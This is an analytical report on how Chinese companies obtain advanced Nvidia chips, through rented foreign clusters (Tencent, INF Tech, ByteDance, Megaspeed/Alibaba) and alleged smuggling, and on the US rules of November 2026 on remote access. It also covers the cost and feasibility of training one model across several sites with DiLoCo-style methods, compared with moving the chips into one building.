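Until November 2026, US rules controlled where advanced chips went and who received them, but not who used them over the internet. According to The Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026), exporters needed a licence to send the chips to about 40 countries, or to a company headquartered in China wherever it operated. Exporters needed no licence to send them to a Japanese company in Osaka, which could then rent them to a Chinese customer. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) confirms that Chinese companies could use advanced chips this way.

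Epoch AI notes that renting was "generally permitted" but not always legal, because end-use restrictions and sanctions lists still applied. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, published in January 2025, would have tightened controls on chips going to foreign data centres, but the Trump administration announced that May that it would not enforce the rule.

Renting was already common. In January 2025 Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis said in ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION* that ByteDance was a top customer of Oracle, Google and several other cloud companies. He also said Malaysia had been adding about three gigawatts of data-centre capacity over a few years, much of it for ByteDance and other Chinese companies. People in the Malaysian industry report about half that much current capacity, so he may have been including data centres still under construction.

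Price is another reason to rent. The Japanese company Datasection, which reportedly rents chips to Tencent, agreed in December 2025 to pay $521 million for 1,250 B300 servers, or about $417,000 each. In October 2026, sellers in mainland China were asking over 20 million yuan, roughly $3 million, for an eight-chip Blackwell server. Prices may have risen everywhere in those ten months, but a sevenfold difference still makes smuggled hardware a poor choice for any company that can rent.

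### Tencent's clusters in Japan and Australia

Datasection used to sell marketing software. It now runs data centres, and people familiar with its contracts told the *Financial Times* that its main customer is Tencent. The company itself mentions only a "major customer". The Russian technology site ServerNews, which summarises the newspaper's report, gives details of two sites:

- **Osaka.** Datasection signed a $406 million contract in July 2025 and paid $272 million for 5,000 B200s, which arrived in August. Tencent is reportedly the only user.
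- **Sydney.** A second contract, worth $800 million, covers a site for tens of thousands of B300s. The first 10,000 are the ones Datasection bought for $521 million.

The Osaka and Sydney chips together make up the 15,000 Blackwell chips in press reports about Tencent. They are equivalent to about 37,500 H100s, but the two sites are thousands of kilometres apart. Osaka has the equivalent of about 12,500 H100s, enough for a GPT-4-sized training run in less than seven weeks. The first 10,000 chips in Sydney would be twice as powerful as Osaka's. Lee and Chen report in *Inventec wins Datasection server deal to supply first B300 AI supercluster* that these 10,000 chips are meant to form a single cluster.

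The evidence is stronger for Osaka, where the chips were in use by late 2025, than for Sydney, where it consists of contracts and a purchase. Neither contract shows whether Tencent trains models on the chips or uses them to answer users. Datasection says Nvidia and the US Commerce Department approved its use of the chips.

### INF Tech's 2,300 chips

INF Tech, an AI start-up in Shanghai, got access to a smaller cluster through the Indonesian telecoms company Indosat Ooredoo Hutchison. Indosat paid about $100 million for 32 GB200 racks after securing INF Tech as a client. At 72 chips per rack, that is 2,304 chips, or about 5,800 H100e. At 40% utilisation, the cluster could repeat the pre-training of DeepSeek's V4-Pro in about seven weeks.

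Accounts conflict over where the racks are. PC Gamer's *A Wall Street Journal investigation claims to have tracked how 2,300 Nvidia* says workers installed them in China in October 2025. But it also reports that export-control lawyers told the *Journal* that the arrangement complied with US rules, which prohibited sending Blackwell chips to China without a licence. Indosat's chief executive defended the deal by saying that the company treats all customers from outside Indonesia alike, which suggests that Indosat hosts the machines itself.

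The racks are therefore probably in Indonesia, with INF Tech using them remotely. If so, this is a rented cluster rather than a smuggled one. If they are in China, they would form one of the largest known clusters of smuggled chips.

### ByteDance's plan in Malaysia

ByteDance has the largest rental plan with a published chip count. In March 2026 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that ByteDance was working with the cloud company Aolani to deploy 36,000 B200s in Malaysia, at a cost of about $2.5 billion. W.Media's *ByteDance deploys 36,000 Nvidea B200 chips worth US$ 2.5 billion in Malaysia* (2026) also lists 500 "GPUs", which makes sense if the chips come in 500 racks of 72.

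The planned 36,000 chips would equal about 90,000 H100e. In a little over five months at one site, they could do as much computation as was used to train Grok 4. But Aolani said it was then operating only about $100 million worth of hardware, or roughly 1,400 chips at the planned price. The reports don't establish whether all 36,000 would be in one place, and the US rules that took effect in November 2026 may block delivery of the rest.

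### Megaspeed: 136,000 chips imported, 86,000 catalogued

Megaspeed is a Singaporean company that rents out Nvidia chips in Malaysia and Indonesia. Some of its customers are Chinese, and US investigators suspect that some of its machines may have gone on to China.

Megaspeed began in 2023 as an offshoot of 7Road, a Chinese gaming company. That November, a shell company owned by Tan Yong Pong, a Singaporean who is now Megaspeed's chief executive, bought it. Four days later it became an official Nvidia cloud partner. It ended the year with $5.7 million in cash, but Thairath Online's *Who is Megaspeed?* (2025), which summarises a Bloomberg investigation, reports that it had imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware by November 2025. According to Malaysian and Indonesian customs records, this amounted to about 136,000 chips, more than half of them Blackwells.

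Nvidia inspected Megaspeed's data centres and catalogued servers and racks equivalent to about 86,000 chips. The remaining 50,000 chips, or about 111,000 H100e, are in Epoch AI's list of alleged cases.

Some of the missing chips may have been in storage. Nvidia's inspectors saw only a few thousand Blackwells at the data centres, according to *Megaspeed's Nvidia imports far exceed usage data, stoking China diversion concerns*. Nvidia later said it had also checked warehouses and identified "substantially" all the products sent to Megaspeed, but it didn't disclose how many chips it found in the warehouses. In 2024 a US official visited a Malaysian data centre and found Nvidia equipment still in boxes, according to the *New York Times*.

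The timing of Nvidia's count may also explain part of the gap. Megaspeed imported at least 17,544 GB300 chips, worth about $787 million, in November 2025, according to *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (Stanciuc, 2026). Bloomberg's total of 136,000 chips covers imports through that month. If Nvidia counted the chips before that shipment arrived, about 32,500 would be unaccounted for instead of 50,000.

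Other evidence makes Nvidia's reassurances less convincing. Stanciuc reports that two of the eight data-centre operators Nvidia claimed to have visited said they had no Megaspeed hardware. Bloomberg found that Nvidia's count of chips sold to Megaspeed through other hardware companies was 50,000 too low. Nvidia sells most of its data-centre chips through such companies, as Tom's Hardware's *Former Chinese gaming company with China govt ties accused of smuggling* points out. If Nvidia's sales list omitted 50,000 chips, its inspectors could have found nearly everything on the list without finding them.

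Nvidia now says it banned all sales and shipments to Megaspeed in June 2025, five months before the GB300s arrived. A server maker could have bought those chips before the ban and delivered them later. But in mid-November 2025 Nvidia told Bloomberg that it had asked the US government whether it needed to cut Megaspeed off and was told it did not, which seems hard to reconcile with a ban in June.

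The most direct allegation that the chips went to China comes from Indonesia. At the FBI's request, police searched the premises of Megaspeed's local subsidiary earlier in 2026 and found apparently unopened server racks, but no AI chips. *Indonesian police find empty server racks during raid on Megaspeed subsidiary* (The Straits Times, 2026) cites an anonymous senior official who said investigators believe much of the company's hardware went through Indonesia to China. He gave no number. The empty racks are consistent with his claim, but the chips for them may instead have gone to another data centre or never been delivered.

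Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. It has hired an American law firm to carry out a "comprehensive census" of its chips, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026). A census that matched serial numbers to sites could settle much of the dispute, especially if the US government could check it.

### Megaspeed's contracts with Alibaba

In December 2026 Reuters reported on internal Megaspeed records of 110 contract approvals from 2024 and 2025. The records list orders for 2,362 servers with H100s, 2,248 with H200s and 249 GB300 units. The table assumes that each server has eight chips and each GB300 unit is a full rack.

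| Hardware ordered | Chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|
| 2,362 H100 servers | 18,896 | 18,900 |
| 2,248 H200 servers | 17,984 | 18,000 |
| 249 GB300 racks | 17,928 | 44,800 |
| Total | 54,808 | 81,700 |

The customs records support the assumption that each GB300 unit is a full rack. They show 17,544 chips arriving in November 2025, 2% fewer than 249 full racks would hold. If each unit were a single tray with four chips, the 249 units would hold fewer than 1,000 chips.

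Other contracts are with Apex Enterprise Solutions, Alibaba's subsidiary in Singapore. One entry is a $1.52 billion order for 440 systems with Blackwell chips, and another is a refundable deposit of $2.12 billion for 615 systems, according to Head Topics' *Megaspeed Recorded 13.3 Billion Dollars in Nvidia AI Hardware Contracts*. Both work out at about $3.5 million per system. Indosat paid about $3.1 million for each of its racks, so these were probably racks too. In that case:

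440 racks × 72 = 31,680 chips, or about 79,000 H100e

615 racks × 72 = 44,280 chips, or about 111,000 H100e

Adding the two entries could overstate the total, because both amend the same agreement and the larger may include or replace the smaller. The GB300 order may also overlap with them. The contracts total $13.3 billion, nearly three times the customs value of Megaspeed's imports, but that figure could count the same machine twice, once in an order to a supplier and again in a customer's deposit. It may also include orders that were never completed.

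Mint's *Nvidia Blackwell’s $3.6 billion deals* describes the Apex deals as agreements for computing services, under which the chips would stay in data centres abroad. The records don't show that any hardware went to China, or who used the computing power.

CNA's *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed over Nvidia scandal* reports that Apex paid around $4.2 billion in advance to Megaspeed and other companies. These advances could explain how a company with $5.7 million in cash bought billions of dollars' worth of chips. Corporate records obtained for The Straits Times' *Alibaba disputes US blacklisting of Singapore subsidiary over chip rerouting risks* show that in June 2024 Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, pledged some of its computing equipment to Apex as security. A person familiar with the payments told reporters that data-centre companies and their customers often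 make such arrangements.

Alibaba therefore had a plausible way to use tens of thousands of advanced chips without bringing any into China. That doesn't rule out smuggling, but it makes a Chinese customer's money alone poor evidence of it.

### The allegation of 240,000 chips

The Information alleges that a network of linked companies moved at least 240,000 chips to China, far more than the gap in Megaspeed's inventory. Mint reports that about $4.6 billion worth of these chips came through Megaspeed and another $2 billion worth through Speedmatrix, out of an estimated total of $7.5 billion. It says Shanghai Century Litong, the computing-rental company at the Shanghai site, bought more from other sources. That would leave about $900 million worth for Century Litong.

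The $4.6 billion matches Bloomberg's figure for everything Megaspeed had imported by November 2025. If all of those imports went to China, none of the 86,000 chips that Nvidia catalogued in Southeast Asia could have stayed there. The 240,000 may therefore be the number of chips the network acquired, rather than the number that reached China. If Nvidia's catalogue is accurate, at most about 154,000 of the 240,000 could be in China.

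The reported chip types are consistent with the allegation. The Information describes the 240,000 chips as mostly H100s and H200s, while more than half of Megaspeed's 136,000 imports were Blackwells. The 240,000 could still include all of those imports if at least about half of the other 104,000 chips were older models.

Reuters could not verify reports that Megaspeed's former head helped arrange smuggling deals. Megaspeed says it complies with US export controls, and Alibaba says Apex has never diverted restricted chips.

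On November 23, 2026, the US Commerce Department added Megaspeed, Apex, Speedmatrix and four related companies to its Entity List. Suppliers now need a licence to send them goods covered by US export rules, and officials will normally refuse one. IANS's *US curbs exports to Megaspeed, Alibaba unit* notes that the listing isn't a criminal conviction. The Justice Department is running a separate criminal investigation, and authorities in Singapore and Malaysia have their own. Malaysian officials say they have never cleared Speedmatrix of wrongdoing, according to The Korea Times' *Malaysia probes Megaspeed subsidiary over possible AI chip diversion* (2026).

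### Which clusters exceed a few thousand chips at one site?

The table compares the clusters and holdings that are, or might be, large enough to train a model like DeepSeek-V3. It excludes chips that investigators suspect went on to China.

| User and location | Chips | H100e | At one site? |
|---|---|---|---|
| StepFun, China | 4,096 H800s | 4,096 | Yes. The company disclosed one training cluster |
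| Several internet companies, China | About 10,000 H200s each | 10,000 each | Unknown |
| Meituan, China | Over 50,000 Chinese chips | About 38,000 | Reportedly one cluster. Chip count and model unconfirmed |
| Tencent, Osaka | 5,000 B200s | 12,500 | Yes. In use, according to unnamed sources |
| Tencent, Sydney | 10,000 B300s | 25,000 | One cluster planned. Chips ordered |
| INF Tech, probably Indonesia | 2,304 GB200 chips | 5,800 | Apparently. Installed, but location disputed |
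| ByteDance, Malaysia | 36,000 B200s | 90,000 | Unknown. Mostly planned |
| Megaspeed's customers, Southeast Asia | 86,000 catalogued | Unknown | Several sites |

Among foreign clusters larger than DeepSeek's, the one in Osaka has the strongest evidence behind it. Its computing power, 12,500 H100 equivalents, is about ten times that of the restricted chips at the Shanghai site that are identified by model in filings.

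Some of Megaspeed's sites may be as large. If the eight operators that Nvidia listed held all 86,000 catalogued chips, they averaged 10,750 each, and at least one had that many or more. But an operator could have split its chips between several data centres, and two of the eight deny having any of the hardware.

These contracts are far too expensive for most of the universities and institutes that buy four or eight chips at a time. But INF Tech is a start-up, so companies smaller than Tencent can also rent thousands of chips.

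### What the US rules of November 2026 change

The new rules extend export controls to the use of chips in foreign data centres. A supplier needs a licence to provide a Chinese customer with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits in each operation. That limit is equivalent to roughly 750 H100s or 300 B200s, and 300 B200s fill just over four GB200 racks.

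Every rented cluster in the table exceeds that limit. INF Tech's is nearly eight times the limit, and the one planned in Sydney is more than 30 times. Without a licence, a Chinese company can still rent enough chips to fine-tune a large model, but not enough to train one like DeepSeek-V3 in a few months.

The rules also apply to chips that are already installed. A foreign data centre needs authorisation if it starts using them to provide a Chinese company with computing power above the limit, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Operators that already serve such customers have until February 17, 2027, 90 days after November 19, 2026, to obtain a licence. Otherwise they risk restrictions on future exports to them, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

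The requirement still applies to deals made through an intermediary. Katten says the rules also cover customers that train or provide models for Chinese companies, and that the government will presume a supplier knows of a prohibited use if the data centre refuses to give information about its customers. This could affect Tencent's arrangement with Datasection, which reportedly goes through a company in Tokyo.

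Officials will review licence applications case by case, and the rules exempt commercial recommender systems, which choose the videos or products that users see. That exemption could matter a great deal to ByteDance, whose main business depends on such systems. New licence requirements apply to shipments to the United Arab Emirates, as well as to Malaysia and four other countries, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

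It is too early to know how many Chinese companies will lose their rented clusters. Datasection can end its contracts if US rules on China change, and its managers said in 2025 that they would easily find other customers. Alibaba is counting on its own chips to limit the damage, according to The Business Times' *US blacklists Alibaba-owned company in setback to AI ambitions*. Companies without their own chips will have a stronger reason to buy smuggled chips and combine them into larger clusters than when they could rent thousands of Blackwells legally.

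## How does pooling work, and what does it cost?

A buyer with chips at several sites can train one model on all of them if the sites exchange data rarely enough for an ordinary long-distance link to handle. In the usual method, each site must also be large enough to hold its own copy of the model. The best available estimate is that eight sites need about 1.5 times as much computation as one site to reach the same quality, but it comes from models hundreds of times smaller than DeepSeek-V3.

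### From ordinary training to DiLoCo

In ordinary data-parallel training, each group of chips holds a copy of the model, and the groups average their corrections at every step. This keeps the copies identical, but the whole cluster can run only as fast as its slowest chip and slowest link.

Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, proposed letting the copies drift apart for a while. Their method, Distributed Low-Communication training, works in rounds:

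1. Every site starts with the same copy of the model.
2. Each site trains its copy on its own data for many steps without contacting the others.
3. Each site works out how far every parameter has moved since the round began.
4. The sites average these changes.
5. A second procedure, the outer optimiser, applies the average to the model as it stood at the start of the round.
6. Every site receives the result, and the next round begins.

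For M sites, with θ standing for the model's parameters:

average change = (1/M) × Σ (θ at start − θ at each site)

new θ = outer optimiser (θ at start, average change)

Suppose one parameter starts at 1.00 and four sites end the round with 0.90, 0.94, 0.88 and 0.92. The sites lowered it by 0.09 on average, so plain averaging would set it to 0.91. The outer optimiser also has momentum, so it adds part of the movement from earlier rounds. If the parameter has been falling for some time, it ends up below 0.91. Douillard and colleagues found that momentum produces much better models than plain averaging. With eight workers, their method matched ordinary training while communicating 500 times less.

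### The traffic between sites

A model with 100 billion parameters, at 16 bits each, takes up 200 gigabytes, or 1,600 gigabits. A 10-gigabit link carries that in 160 seconds and a one-gigabit link in almost 27 minutes. The table shows the share of time the chips would spend working if each training step took 20 seconds and the chips stopped during every exchange.

| Steps between exchanges | 10-gigabit link | 1-gigabit link |
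|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11% | 1% |
| 30 | 79% | 27% |
| 100 | 93% | 56% |
| 500 | 98% | 86% |

These figures are based on one transfer of the model per exchange. Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, note that a common averaging method moves about twice the model's size over each participant's link, which would double the waiting time.

Engineers can shorten the wait without lengthening the rounds. They can split the model into fragments and send them in turn while training continues. With 24 fragments, a site would send about 8 gigabytes per step, which takes 7 seconds on a 10-gigabit link, well within a 20-second step. They can also compress the changes by sending them at 4 bits instead of 16, which cuts the transfer time from 160 seconds to 40. Some methods send only the largest changes and save the rest for later rounds.

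Larger models need faster links. *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (Charles, Teston and colleagues, 2025) used simulations to estimate the link speed needed to train a 671-billion-parameter model like DeepSeek-V3. Keeping the chips busy 95% of the time would require 687 gigabits per second if sites exchanged data at every step, but 28 if they exchanged it every 300 steps. With the longer interval, the sites' copies of the model drift further apart and the finished model is slightly worse, though this effect is weaker in larger models.

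### The smallest useful site

Exchanging data between sites less often does not reduce the memory each site needs. Training usually takes 16 bytes of memory per parameter, not counting intermediate results. A model with 100 billion parameters therefore needs 1.6 terabytes, which fills 20 H100s of 80 gigabytes each. A model with a trillion parameters needs at least 200 at every site.

By the same rule, a university with one server of eight H100s could hold a model of at most 40 billion parameters. A hundred such universities could use DiLoCo to train that model faster, but not to train a bigger one.

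Several methods lower this minimum:

- **Ordinary memory.** A site can move some of the training data out of the chips' own memory while they don't need it.
- **Split copies.** Several sites can hold one copy between them, each with a few of the model's layers. Avraham and colleagues cut a model with 8.6 billion parameters into seven stages, so each participant needed roughly 20 gigabytes, which the better gaming cards have. But the sites must then pass intermediate results to each other for every batch of data. The system made this workable by compressing that traffic about a hundredfold.
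- **Mixed pools.** *Heterogeneous Low-Bandwidth Pre-Training of LLMs* (2026) combines large sites that each hold a full copy with groups of small ones that share a copy. The tests went only up to one billion parameters.

Splitting a 100-billion-parameter model into seven stages would cut the minimum per site from 20 H100s to three. Nobody is known to have completed a training run of that size this way.

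### Experiments with controlled conditions

Charles and colleagues at Google made the most careful measurements of the penalty. They trained models with 35 million to 2.4 billion parameters, both in the ordinary way and with DiLoCo, and searched for the best settings for each. They then trained models with 4 and 10 billion parameters using settings predicted from the smaller ones. They calculated the effect of slow links instead of measuring it. The table gives the difference in loss (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) compared with ordinary training.

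| Parameters | 2 copies | 4 copies | 8 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | +0.7% | +2.0% | +3.9% |
| 2.4 billion | −0.1% | +0.3% | +1.1% |
| 10 billion | −0.2% | +0.3% | Not tested |

A model needs a lot of extra training to make up for even these small percentages. In the study's fitted curve for ordinary training, loss falls so slowly that making up a 1.1% difference takes about 26% more computation. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) uses the same study and estimates that going from one node to eight takes 1.5 times the computation. This figure is probably higher because the comparison is with a single copy trained with DiLoCo's outer optimiser, which did slightly better than ordinary training.

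It is unclear whether the penalty disappears in large models. The fitted curves imply that training with four copies should match ordinary training at around 4 billion parameters and beat it at 10 billion. In the actual runs, it was 0.2% worse at 4 billion and 0.3% worse at 10 billion. The settings for those runs may have been imperfect, but the results are a reason not to assume that the penalty would disappear in a model with hundreds of billions of parameters.

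Google's later results are more favourable. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) compares ordinary training with training on eight groups of chips that don't wait for each other. The two methods produced models with about the same scores on standard tests. This held for models of 2, 5 and 9 billion parameters and for two mixture-of-experts models with up to 3.8 billion active parameters. But small differences in loss may not show up in test scores, so these results don't rule out a small penalty.

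*DiLoCoX* (2025) reports pre-training a 107-billion-parameter model, the largest in any of these studies, over a one-gigabit network. It claims a 357-fold speed-up, presumably over ordinary training on the same network, with a negligible loss of quality. This is good evidence that a model of that size can be trained over a slow link, but it doesn't show that one can be fully trained on a trillion tokens across distant sites.

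### Runs over real long-distance links

*OpenDiLoCo* (2024) describes an early training run across continents. Four workers trained a model with 1.1 billion parameters, each working alone for about 67 minutes between exchanges. Later groups trained much larger models. The table compares four of them with DeepSeek-V3, using the six-operations rule to estimate computation. The last column shows how many H100s at one site could do the same computation in 90 days at 40% utilisation.

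| Run | Parameters | Tokens | FLOP | Participants | H100s at one site |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6.0 × 10²² | Up to 14 servers with 8 H100s | 20 |
| Consilience | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10²³ | Approved contributors | 90 |
| Pluralis-8B | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 2.6 × 10²² | 330 nodes, mostly consumer cards | 8 |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²³ | Up to 20, with at least 8 B200s each | 150 |
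| DeepSeek-V3 | 37 billion active | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | One cluster | 1,100 |

*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes its training run as the largest of its kind. The run used a seventh of DeepSeek-V3's computation and about a thousandth of Grok 4's. A buyer with 19 servers in one room could have done the same computation in three months. The completed runs over the internet therefore show that the method works, but they haven't tested it at a scale that would be hard for a single site.

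The Covenant participants trained for 20 minutes at a time, then spent 70 seconds exchanging changes to the model, so their chips were busy 94.5% of the time. For INTELLECT-1, which trained a model a seventh as large, the figure was 82%. The 94.5% isn't comparable to the 40% utilisation used elsewhere, which is a share of peak speed. By that measure, Covenant's B200s reached about 24%.

The network speeds reported for Covenant are also hard to reconcile with the 70 seconds. The compression leaves about 0.22 bits per parameter, so each participant's update is 2 gigabytes. Downloading 19 of them would take about ten minutes at the stated limit of 500 megabits per second. To do it in 70 seconds, a participant would need more than 4 gigabits per second. A data centre can manage that speed, but the run is weaker evidence than it seems that this kind of training works over home internet connections.

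The pooled models varied in quality. Covenant-72B got 67.1% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, slightly more than Meta's Llama-2-70B and the similar-sized LLM360 K2, both trained in ordinary clusters. It did worse than both on some other tests. Lidin and colleagues caution that the models were trained on different data and with different recipes. Llama-2 also dates from 2023, so the comparison doesn't show that Covenant-72B is close to today's leading models. The Consilience checkpoint got 24.2% on MMLU, about what random guessing would give, but nobody has shown that pooling caused the low score.

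Two other projects compared pooled runs with central ones. Pluralis-8B processed 63% as many tokens per unit of computing power as an H100 cluster and ended with nearly the same loss as a central reference run. *Cross-Facility LLM Pre-training on HPC* (2026) reports a worse result from pooling three dissimilar supercomputers. After 20,000 steps, the pooled model had a perplexity of 34.7, against 28.2 for the central one. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely next tokens a model is choosing among, so lower is better. The pooled model's loss was about 6% higher, a gap several times what Google found with eight copies of its larger models. The model was small and the three sites were very uneven, which may explain part of the difference.

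### Eight sites of 256 chips against one of 2,048

DeepSeek's pre-training of V3 took 54 days on 2,048 H800s. Suppose a buyer had the same chips at eight sites with 256 each. With Epoch AI's penalty of 1.5, the job would take:

54 days × 1.5 = 81 days

If the chips also spent 5% of their time waiting for the network, as in Google's simulation with a 28-gigabit link, the total would be about 85 days. With the same waiting but the lower penalty of 1.26, it would be about 72 days. Even without any waiting, the buyer would need 384 chips at each site, or 3,072 in all, to finish in the original 54 days at the higher penalty.

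A site of 256 chips would take about 430 days on its own. Pooling is therefore about five times as fast as using one of these sites, but much worse than having one large cluster.

Each site has enough memory for V3. By the 16-byte rule, its 671 billion parameters need 10.7 terabytes, and 256 H800s have 20.5. DeepSeek's V4-Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters, would need 25.6 terabytes. It would fit on 256 H200s, but it would fit on 256 H800s only if some of the data were moved into ordinary memory.

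Pooling requires more computation as the number of sites grows. Epoch AI's naive extrapolation is that 10,000 nodes would need six times as much computation as one. On the same curve, 256 sites with one server each would need about three times as much, and no single site could hold a full copy of V3. Pooling is therefore much more useful to someone with eight medium-sized sites than to someone with hundreds of tiny ones.

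All these figures are extrapolated from a result for ordinary models with 2.4 billion parameters to a mixture-of-experts model almost 300 times as large. The true penalty could be close to zero, as Google's later tests suggest, or larger than 1.5.

### Mixed chips, failures and uneven sites

A buyer who collected chips over several years may have A100s at one site and H100s at another. An A100 has about a third of an H100's peak speed. If seven sites with H100s had to wait for an eighth with the same number of A100s, the pool would do the work of only two and a half H100 sites, so the buyer would do better to leave the slow site out.

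Decoupled DiLoCo avoids this by letting each site train at its own speed. A central program collects changes from whichever sites are ready, waits briefly for others, and gives more weight to sites that have processed more data. Google tested it on two generations of its TPU chips, where the slowest group was 18% behind the fastest, and then added another 10% of random variation. When every group had to wait for all the others, the chips were busy 84% of the time. When the program waited only briefly, they were busy all the time and the model was about as good. When it didn't wait at all, the model was clearly worse.

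An 18% gap is small compared with the threefold difference between an A100 and an H100, or the sevenfold difference between an A100 and a B200. Avraham and colleagues found that training still worked despite speed differences of up to ten to one, but only in tests with a model of about one billion parameters. Their system performed worse when fewer than about 85% of the participants joined an averaging round, and recovered once it dropped the failing participants.

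Pooling limits the damage from breakdowns, because a failure stops one site instead of the whole run. Google simulated 1.2 million chips that each failed about once a year. When split into eight independent groups, the chips did useful work 88% of the time, compared with 58% for ordinary training that could adjust its size when chips failed. At that failure rate, a pool of 2,048 chips would lose one only about every four hours, so pooling would help much less.

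Training can also continue as participants join and leave. At least 70 participants joined the Covenant run at some point, and an average of 17 contributed to each round. Because the participants were strangers, the project needed a program to check whether each contribution improved the model. A company linking its own sites could do without that program.

### Why reinforcement learning spreads more easily

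In reinforcement learning, most of the chip time goes to having the model write answers, which each server can do on its own. Only the step that adjusts the model to favour better answers needs a training cluster.

Generating answers also takes much less memory than training, because it needs the parameters but not the other data that training keeps in memory. At two bytes each, 100 billion parameters fit on three H100s, with a little room for working memory, whereas training them takes 20. A site with one ordinary eight-chip server is therefore useful.

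Data flows mostly from the training cluster to the servers. The cluster sends out new copies of the model, 200 gigabytes each in this example, and receives text. Ten million tokens of answers take up only about 40 megabytes. The servers don't have to stop for each new copy, because the method still works when their version is a few steps out of date. Epoch AI puts the usual lag at two to five steps.

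The company Prime Intellect used this approach for INTELLECT-2, in which more than 800 nodes helped train an existing model with 32 billion parameters. Generating answers took four times as much computing power as the training itself. At that ratio, a developer with 1,000 similar chips could keep 200 together and scatter the other 800. Prime Intellect nevertheless ran its larger successor, INTELLECT-3, at a central site.

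Reinforcement learning needs a pre-trained model to start from. A buyer with scattered chips can download one, but the result will depend partly on how good that model is.

### China's plans to link its data centres

The Chinese government wants to connect data centres across the country, mostly for reasons unrelated to smuggled chips. In October 2026 the Communist Party's Central Committee and the State Council issued guidelines for an integrated national computing network, according to Ginger River Review's *China's Plan for a "High-Speed Rail" of Computing Power*. Global Times' *Inner Mongolia accelerates computing power network construction to boost AI, digital economy* describes the aim as joining scattered facilities into one system and using them more efficiently. Inner Mongolia, one of the main hubs, had only about a seventh of national computing power in May 2026.

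Much of this plan is about sharing capacity. China Daily's *National computing grid to become 'public utility'* (2026) compares using the intended service to flipping a light switch. A network that sends each customer's job to whichever data centre has room would use idle chips, but it wouldn't combine them for a single training run.

Liu Yunjie, chief scientist at Purple Mountain Laboratories in Nanjing, wrote in the Communist Party journal *Qiushi* that a Chinese project had trained a model across distant sites, and that tests across 2,000 kilometres reached 98% of the efficiency of a single cluster. His laboratory specialises in networks that link such sites, and he is calling for a national one, so the figure needs independent confirmation.

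The result is plausible if the link was fast enough. A signal takes only about 10 milliseconds to travel 2,000 kilometres through optical fibre, which is negligible in a 20-second step, so the main obstacle is the amount of data. With a link of several hundred gigabits per second, sites could exchange corrections at every step, as in ordinary training, and avoid DiLoCo's loss of quality. If the sites exchanged corrections less often in the test, 98% efficiency may mean only that the chips stayed busy, and the model could still have been worse.

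American companies, by contrast, are interested in joining sites because one place may not have enough electricity. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* examines a 10-gigawatt training run spread over a dozen sites, but predicts that developers will build single sites of several gigawatts first.

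## When would a buyer pool sites instead of moving the chips together?

A buyer who owns all the chips and has a building with enough power should usually move them there. Pooling sites requires extra computation in every training run, while the buyer pays for the move only once.

The eight sites with 256 H800s each would take 72 to 85 days to repeat the pre-training of DeepSeek-V3 if pooled, compared with 54 days if all the chips were in one building. A buyer who can move and reconnect the servers within the 18 to 31 days saved would therefore finish sooner by moving them, even on the first run. At the higher penalty of 1.5, pooling also wastes a third of the chips' computing power. At Lui's price, 2,048 chips in servers cost about $72 million, so the wasted third is worth $24 million. Transport should cost very little by comparison, because the 224 servers that have to move are each about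 the size of a large suitcase and would fit in a few lorries.

The building that receives the chips needs about 3 megawatts of power, plus cooling and a network that can connect 2,048 chips. Nvidia argues that buyers of smuggled chips will struggle with this kind of project.

### Nvidia's case against smuggled data centres

In May 2025 Jensen Huang said that Nvidia's hardware was too large to smuggle easily and that there was no evidence of diversion to China (Fortune, 2025). Two months later the *Financial Times* reported that smugglers had moved $1 billion worth of chips. Nvidia then called data centres built from smuggled products "a losing proposition, both technically and economically", because it services and supports only authorised products (Newsio, *Nvidia addresses AI chip smuggling says bootleg datacenters are a losing proposition*, 2025). In November a spokesman, John Rizzo, said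 that Nvidia doesn't repair restricted products either (TechSpot). By May 2026 the company was calling diversion "a recipe for failure" (Gerut, *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled*, 2026).

At least a dozen companies in Shenzhen repair H100s, A100s and similar chips, according to The Decoder's *Reuters says at least a dozen Shenzhen firms repair banned Nvidia H100*. One repairs up to 200 chips a month and charges about a tenth of a chip's original price. Another repairs up to 500 a month and has a test room for 256 servers, according to BNN Bloomberg's *In China repair demand for banned Nvidia AI chipsets booms* (2025). DeepSeek trained V3 on the same number of eight-chip servers.

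Training interruptions give a rough idea of how much repair work a cluster needs. A cluster of 2,048 chips would have about 29 interruptions a month at the rate Meta recorded with Llama 3. Even if every interruption meant a failed chip, the larger repair firm could keep 17 such clusters running. A cluster of 30,000 chips would have more than 400 interruptions a month, and repairing that many chips would take up most of the firm's capacity.

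Nvidia's argument about the network is stronger. DIGITIMES reports that Chinese sellers offer ready-built servers with the software already installed, and PC Gamer reports that some advertise them as "plug-and-play". That makes one server easy to start, but hundreds of servers also need switches, cables and engineers who can tune them to work together. Solar Open's developers found this with only 60 servers. Buyers can get the equipment, though, since the inventory from the Shanghai complex lists more than 10,000 network cards.

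Chips of different generations slow each other down when they share a training run, but that is no reason to keep them in separate cities. The buyer can put H100s and Blackwells in one hall and give them different jobs, or connect the two groups with a short private cable and train across them using low-communication methods.

The economic half of the argument depends on the buyer's alternatives. According to a Reuters report cited by TechRadar, a server with eight B300s cost around $1 million on China's grey market in April 2026, more than twice what Datasection had agreed to pay a few months earlier. But a buyer who has already paid the higher price has paid it whether the servers stay at separate sites or are moved together.

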